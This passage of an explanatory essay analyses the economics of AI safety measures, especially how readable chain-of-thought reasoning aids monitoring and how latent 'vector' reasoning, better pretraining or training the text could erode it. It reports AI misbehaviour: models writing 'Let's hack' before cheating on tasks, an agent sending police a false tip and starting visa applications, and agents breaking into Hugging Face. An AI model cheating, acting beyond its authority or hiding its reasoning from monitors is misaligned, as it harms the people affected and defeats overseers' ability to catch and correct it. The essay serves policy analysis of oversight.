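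Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something very much like the old policy. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure partners selling the models used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal.

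So the norm produced a protection that the market probably wouldn't have. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether it was worth the effort. Anthropic introduced the full set of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company can spend a long time paying to prevent a disaster that it can neither rule out nor show to be likely.

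Karnofsky thinks that meeting the next level of security on time might have required a pause of several years. He says he wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", because people will work around rules that seem unreasonable, or turn against safety altogether. Williams and Freund say the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model was more dangerous, because that finding would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

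That is a fair criticism of the old policy, but dropping the promise also has a drawback. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought its models were dangerous, and a report that describes the danger while the company carries on will get less attention. Williams and Freund support the revision on balance, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still expect the change to make the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

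Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals instead of making the promise. It sets the goals itself and judges its own progress in most cases. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, some of them citing what competitors might do. This looks like the collapse of a conditional norm, though the companies may have been responding to the same competitive pressure rather than to each other's announcements. The review doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

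The French company Mistral, which came last in the review, told Axios that the grading penalises companies like itself that release their models openly. Businesses can adapt Mistral's models and build in whatever controls they need, and open models also let outsiders check a company's claims. But a business will build in only the controls that benefit it. In Tsoy's model, firms that use an open model generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider is doing training that benefits all of them.

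### Liability

Laws could make developers keep a safety feature after customers stop paying for it. Kahn reports growing interest in strict liability, which holds people responsible for harm even if they were careful. Many places already apply it to people who keep tigers.

In the simplified model with one firm, a law that doubled the private cost of accidents would increase safety data by 59 percent and reduce the accident rate by 21 percent. This incentive wouldn't depend on customers noticing or minding the accidents, so it would remain if their tastes changed.

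The effect of a liability law on safety depends on whether the law adds liability or only moves it. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves some existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety stays the same because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. New liability, for harm that nobody was paying for, usually increases safety. But it can reduce safety if most of the new cost comes from accidents that training can't prevent, because the business shrinks and has less reason to invest.

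Victims and courts also have to find out what happened. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and had started to fill in visa applications. This did little damage, but Kahn notes that Anthropic told the authorities only months later, apparently because it had just discovered the incidents in its own records. If only the developer has the records, a victim may never know whom to sue.

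Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open models, and could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for accidents its customers cause may prefer to run a customer's type of business, such as a travel agency, itself. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so strict liability gives it no more financial reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it.

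### Minimum standards

A minimum standard applies regardless of what a company could afford to pay after an accident. Suppose the law requires at least 80 units of safety data and a firm already uses 100, so the law changes nothing at first. If the private cost of accidents then halves, the firm would prefer to cut back to 63 units but can only go down to 80, so the accident rate rises by 12 percent instead of 26 percent. A standard can therefore make a gain more durable even if it seems pointless when legislators pass it.

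In Tsoy's model, standards never reduce safety investment as long as everyone stays in the market, although a very strict one could drive the provider out. Tsoy contrasts this with a 2025 model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which a weak standard can make AI less safe. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which regulators are far from achieving for AI. Although they can count pieces of training data, they can't yet measure how likely a model is to escape human control.

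Voluntary policies have already helped produce some standards. According to Williams and Freund, legislators drew on companies' frameworks when writing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Karnofsky says this was one of the original goals, and that he hoped voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation if there was enough political support. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs had a similar effect, though the company expected to profit from the substitutes.

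The laws have at least led companies to publish more documents. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but found that some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary. If companies can lower their standards whenever competition gets harder, legislators who copy those standards need to do so before the companies lower them.

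### Insurance and procurement

Insurance could help with the kind of accident Tsoy models. An insurer that covers thousands of customer-service chatbots would soon learn which ones give bad advice, just as boiler insurers learned from explosions, and could charge their owners more. Higher premiums would keep up the pressure for safety even when customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

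Insurance would do much less about the risk of biological weapons or loss of control. Insurers have even fewer past claims to learn from in these cases than they do for refinery explosions, and they could exclude such disasters from their policies. AI models also change every few months, so even a good safety record for one version may be weak evidence about the next.

Procurement requirements can give developers a commercial reason to add a safety feature when they would otherwise have none. Suppose a weapons filter costs a developer $30 million a year, and a government will buy only from developers that use one. If the contract is worth $50 million a year in profit, the filter pays for itself. But the government would have to require the filter in everything the developer sells. Otherwise, the developer could sell a filtered model to the government and an unfiltered one to everyone else.

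The developer would then have a reason to keep the filter only while the government wanted it. A new administration could drop the requirement without passing a law, or use the same contracts to demand fewer limits, as the Pentagon did.

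## Readable AI reasoning as a by-product of performance

Readable AI reasoning was a by-product of improving performance, unlike a weapons filter, which developers add on purpose. In the early 2020s, researchers found that language models solved harder problems when asked to work through the steps in writing. Developers then trained models to write out these steps, called a *chain of thought*, at length before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023.

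Training typically rewards a reasoning model for a correct final answer and not for the text before it. The model learns to write whatever helps it get the answer right, which has mostly been ordinary English, so people can often read how it reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) reports that models about to cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack".

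Readable reasoning is the purest AI example of a safety gain that came as a side effect. Developers only wanted better answers, but readable reasoning also made misbehaviour easier to catch, which gave everyone else some protection. RLHF is a less pure example because developers chose which answers to treat as harmful.

Writing out reasoning can make a model much more accurate, but the effect depends on the task. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small language models on school maths problems. A model that answered immediately got about a quarter of them right, while one that wrote out its steps got 62 percent. On common-sense questions, writing out the steps lowered accuracy from 68 percent to 63 percent. A developer whose customers asked only such questions would have no performance reason to keep the written steps.

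*Monitorability* is how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting tested, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only a model's actions and answers. In two of the company's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies this kind of training.

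### Why hard reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers. The model runs through the stack once for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Information from a late layer can reach an early one only through the token the model has just written, which it reads at the bottom of the stack on the next run.

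Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. A single run can complete at most 100 steps, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back at least nine times. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a Transformer must use text as its working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. The design doesn't require that text to be English, but models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

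Models also write out reasoning they could do without text. This helps people monitor easier tasks, but the developer loses no performance if it disappears. The performance benefit protects readability only when a task is too hard to do without text. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that takes planning, would require hard reasoning. But they warn that some dangerous actions won't, and that the text may leave out important reasoning even on hard tasks.

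### How developers could lose it

Korbak and colleagues describe four developments that could make reasoning unreadable:

- Developers may do much more training on correct answers. Human writing then shapes the model less, and its text may drift away from normal English.
- They may train the text directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, so that it no longer reflects how the model reached its answer.
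- Training the final answer to please people may change the reasoning as well, because the same parts of the model produce both.
- New designs may let models do long calculations internally, without writing anything down.

Some readers already found passages of reasoning from o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, hard to decipher.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to make several of these changes. Every word costs money to produce, which encourages them to shorten the text. If customers can read it, developers also have a reason to make it look respectable. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing the chain of thought to users, partly because legal and reputational worries could lead developers to train it to "look safe". Although concern for reputation has made chatbots more polite, this kind of training could make them harder to oversee.

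### The monitorability tax

Inside a model, information is represented as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. When the model writes a word, it reduces that information to one choice from its vocabulary. A choice among 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, has room for 64,000. Even if much of that space is useless, the difference may explain why researchers want models to pass vectors back to themselves instead of words. They call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese".

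So far, the published methods for reasoning in vectors use less compute than reasoning in text but are less accurate on maths. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, two models that reasoned in vectors got about 56 percent of the maths problems right. They achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that reasoning in text brought, with far fewer reasoning steps.

The *monitorability tax* is the efficiency a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI has measured a modest version of it in models that still reason in text rather than vectors. A developer can run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor at similar capability, but it uses more computing power and may perform slightly worse.

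Nobody knows how much efficiency a leading model would lose by reasoning in readable text instead of vectors. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 policy paper, treats this as the main uncertainty. In an informal survey of technically minded people in AI safety, the median guess was that vectors would make AI ten times as efficient by the time it matched human abilities in general, but the answers varied hugely. One of the paper's authors guessed that coordination to keep reasoning readable would probably fail if vectors were more than about three times as efficient as text.

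The decision rule $d + L + n + k > 0$ gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing with readable models. If vectors are $g$ times as efficient, the same work would cost $10/g$ billion. Let readability be worth $1 billion a year to the developer for finding faults and catching misbehaviour, so that

$$d = 1 - 10\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

Suppose too that the developer would give up $1 billion to honour a norm of readability, that switching to the new design would cost $2 billion, and that it plans one year ahead:

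| Efficiency gain from vectors | $d$ | $n + k$ | Sum | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | keeps readable reasoning |
| 1.5 times | −2.3 | 3 | 0.7 | keeps it |
| 3 times | −5.7 | 3 | −2.7 | drops it |
| 10 times | −8.0 | 3 | −5.0 | drops it |

With these figures, the developer switches once the gain exceeds about 1.7 times. The switching cost won't delay the change for long, because developers train new models often and can change the design with each one. The pressure to switch is probably stronger than the table shows, since a rival might keep spending $10 billion and do ten times as much reasoning.

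Competition can lead companies to switch to cheaper models whose reasoning nobody can read, even if all of them would prefer readable models. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year while both use readable models. If one switches alone, it earns $13 billion and the other earns $5 billion. If both switch, competition passes the savings on to customers, and each earns $9 billion. Each developer earns more by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and each earns $9 billion instead of $10 billion.

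Readability has some private value. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring. An incident like that increases $d$, but most of the benefit of preventing the next one may go to other people.

### The need for text is shrinking

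The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts for a report published in May 2026. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, conclude that current methods of oversight rest on foundations that are "likely to erode" unless people intervene. The experts disagreed about whether reasoning in vectors would replace text, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

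By December, AISI had evidence from its own pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any steps. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but they suggest that many problems that once required written steps no longer do. Longer problems may still require them.

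The model's design may be part of the reason. In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", in which a model repeatedly runs its internal state through some of its layers before it writes the next word. In the example with 100 layers, this adds steps that never pass through text. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) quotes one of the reporters as saying that the technique can help with cost and performance but makes a model harder to monitor. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) also describes a gain in capability that comes with less human oversight.

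Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak and has warned against a race toward unmonitorable AI. OpenAI was reportedly limiting its use of the technique, so the norm may still have had some influence. But if the report is right, the norm didn't keep the technique out of the company's newest model.

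Models may come to need written reasoning less, even without a new design. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers found that models reason better without text when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of writing. Some design changes also improved models' ability to reason without text. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

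A company could refuse to build models that reason in vectors instead of text and still lose readability by improving pretraining. Every developer wants better pretraining, so this problem is harder to avoid than one caused by a single controversial technique. To keep reasoning readable, the company might have to use a smaller model that reasons for longer, a tradeoff that OpenAI measured in 2025.

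The evidence on later training is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, and that more training after the first stage reduced this control. In November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, one form of such training, can increase this control. They call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, so it isn't clear how much oversight people have already lost.

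### Monitoring the vectors directly

If people could interpret vectors as well as they read text, losing the text would matter much less. Ferreira and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and checking whether a monitor could detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. For most models and tasks, the best monitor was a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal numbers.

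The probes gave these scores on sets of questions that they hadn't trained on, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| | Maths | Common-sense questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model that reasons in text | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| First vector model | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Second vector model | 0.85 | 0.53 |

So reasoning in vectors isn't always harder to monitor, although the second vector model did badly on the common-sense questions. The researchers conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in text.

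This result is encouraging, but it comes from one very small base model and one fairly simple behaviour, which the researchers had trained the models to show. They also had labelled examples of the behaviour for training the probe. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for, which is harder with a probe built for one purpose. Outsiders also rarely have access to a commercial model's internals.

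### Ways to keep reasoning readable

Disclosure is the least demanding remedy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and publish four indicators. Two describe how natural and how faithful the text is, and two measure how much it helps with monitoring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each left something out, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them, so each seems possible to provide. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases most of OpenAI's test data, which should make it cheaper for others to report comparable results.

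Constantin explains that the EU's code of practice turns the reporting that Korbak and his co-authors asked for into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Disclosure lets companies check whether their rivals have switched to vectors, though it doesn't make vectors any less profitable. Being able to check matters if each company will keep its AI's reasoning readable only while the others do.

Companies could also make voluntary commitments, which might be enough if the tax is small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers prefer designs that need text for long reasoning, and avoid training the text to "look nice". Both recommendations apply only "all else equal", and the forum accepts that other considerations may override them; a tenfold gain in efficiency would be a very strong one. AISI is also working on best practice with developers,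 but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) rules out trying to impose requirements.

Governments could instead buy only models that reach some level of monitorability, or require it by law for sufficiently advanced models. In the $10 billion example, these measures would change the largest efficiency gain at which the developer still stays readable:

| Added incentive | Stays readable up to |
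| --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 times |
| Government contracts worth $1 billion a year in profit | 2 times |
| Penalty of $3 billion a year | 3.3 times |
| Penalty of $5 billion a year | 10 times |

Procurement helps when the tax is small, but a threefold tax needs a large penalty that the developer expects to pay. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes a legal case that more capable AI must not come at the expense of scrutiny.

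A law also has to specify what developers must preserve. A ban on reasoning in vectors would miss losses of readability that come from better pretraining. A requirement based on test results would cover both, but regulators would have to trust the tests. Korbak and colleagues think that training the reasoning directly might make models substantially safer. If so, a strict rule against it could do harm.

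National rules might drive research abroad, or leave a country's developers behind foreign ones. An international agreement would address this, and Pachocki calls for more international coordination on AI safety. The United States and China might agree if both governments thought readable reasoning was essential to keeping AI under control. But cheating would be harder to detect than it was with CFC-11, which scientists could measure in the air from far away. AISI's maths test is a partial substitute for such measurements, because it can show that a model reasons well without text even if the developer keeps the design secret. The test wouldn't detect a model that a company used only internally.

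### If an agreement broke down

A temporary agreement could also make things worse. Suppose vectors could make models 1.5 times as efficient in the first year, 3 times in the second, 6 times in the third and 10 times in the fourth. Without an agreement, developers would adopt the improvements gradually, and vectors would make each year's models at most about twice as efficient as the last. If an agreement held for three years and then collapsed, developers could get the tenfold gain almost at once. They would also have the computing power they had built up in the meantime. Capabilities might then jump before anyone had learned to oversee the new models.

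The jump could be smaller than this, because companies have less reason to improve a technique they aren't allowed to use. People could also use the three years to learn to interpret vectors, or to have readable models do safety research they wouldn't trust unreadable ones to do. The author who suggested the threefold limit was undecided, but guessed that readable reasoning was still worth trying to preserve.

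Engineers could reduce both the temptation to switch and the size of any jump by making readable models cheaper. The Chinese company DeepSeek worked hard to make its R1 model's reasoning readable, which suggests that developers can influence readability through training. If readable models then cost only 10 percent more, a company would gain little by breaking an agreement to use them, and a modest norm might be enough without an agreement.
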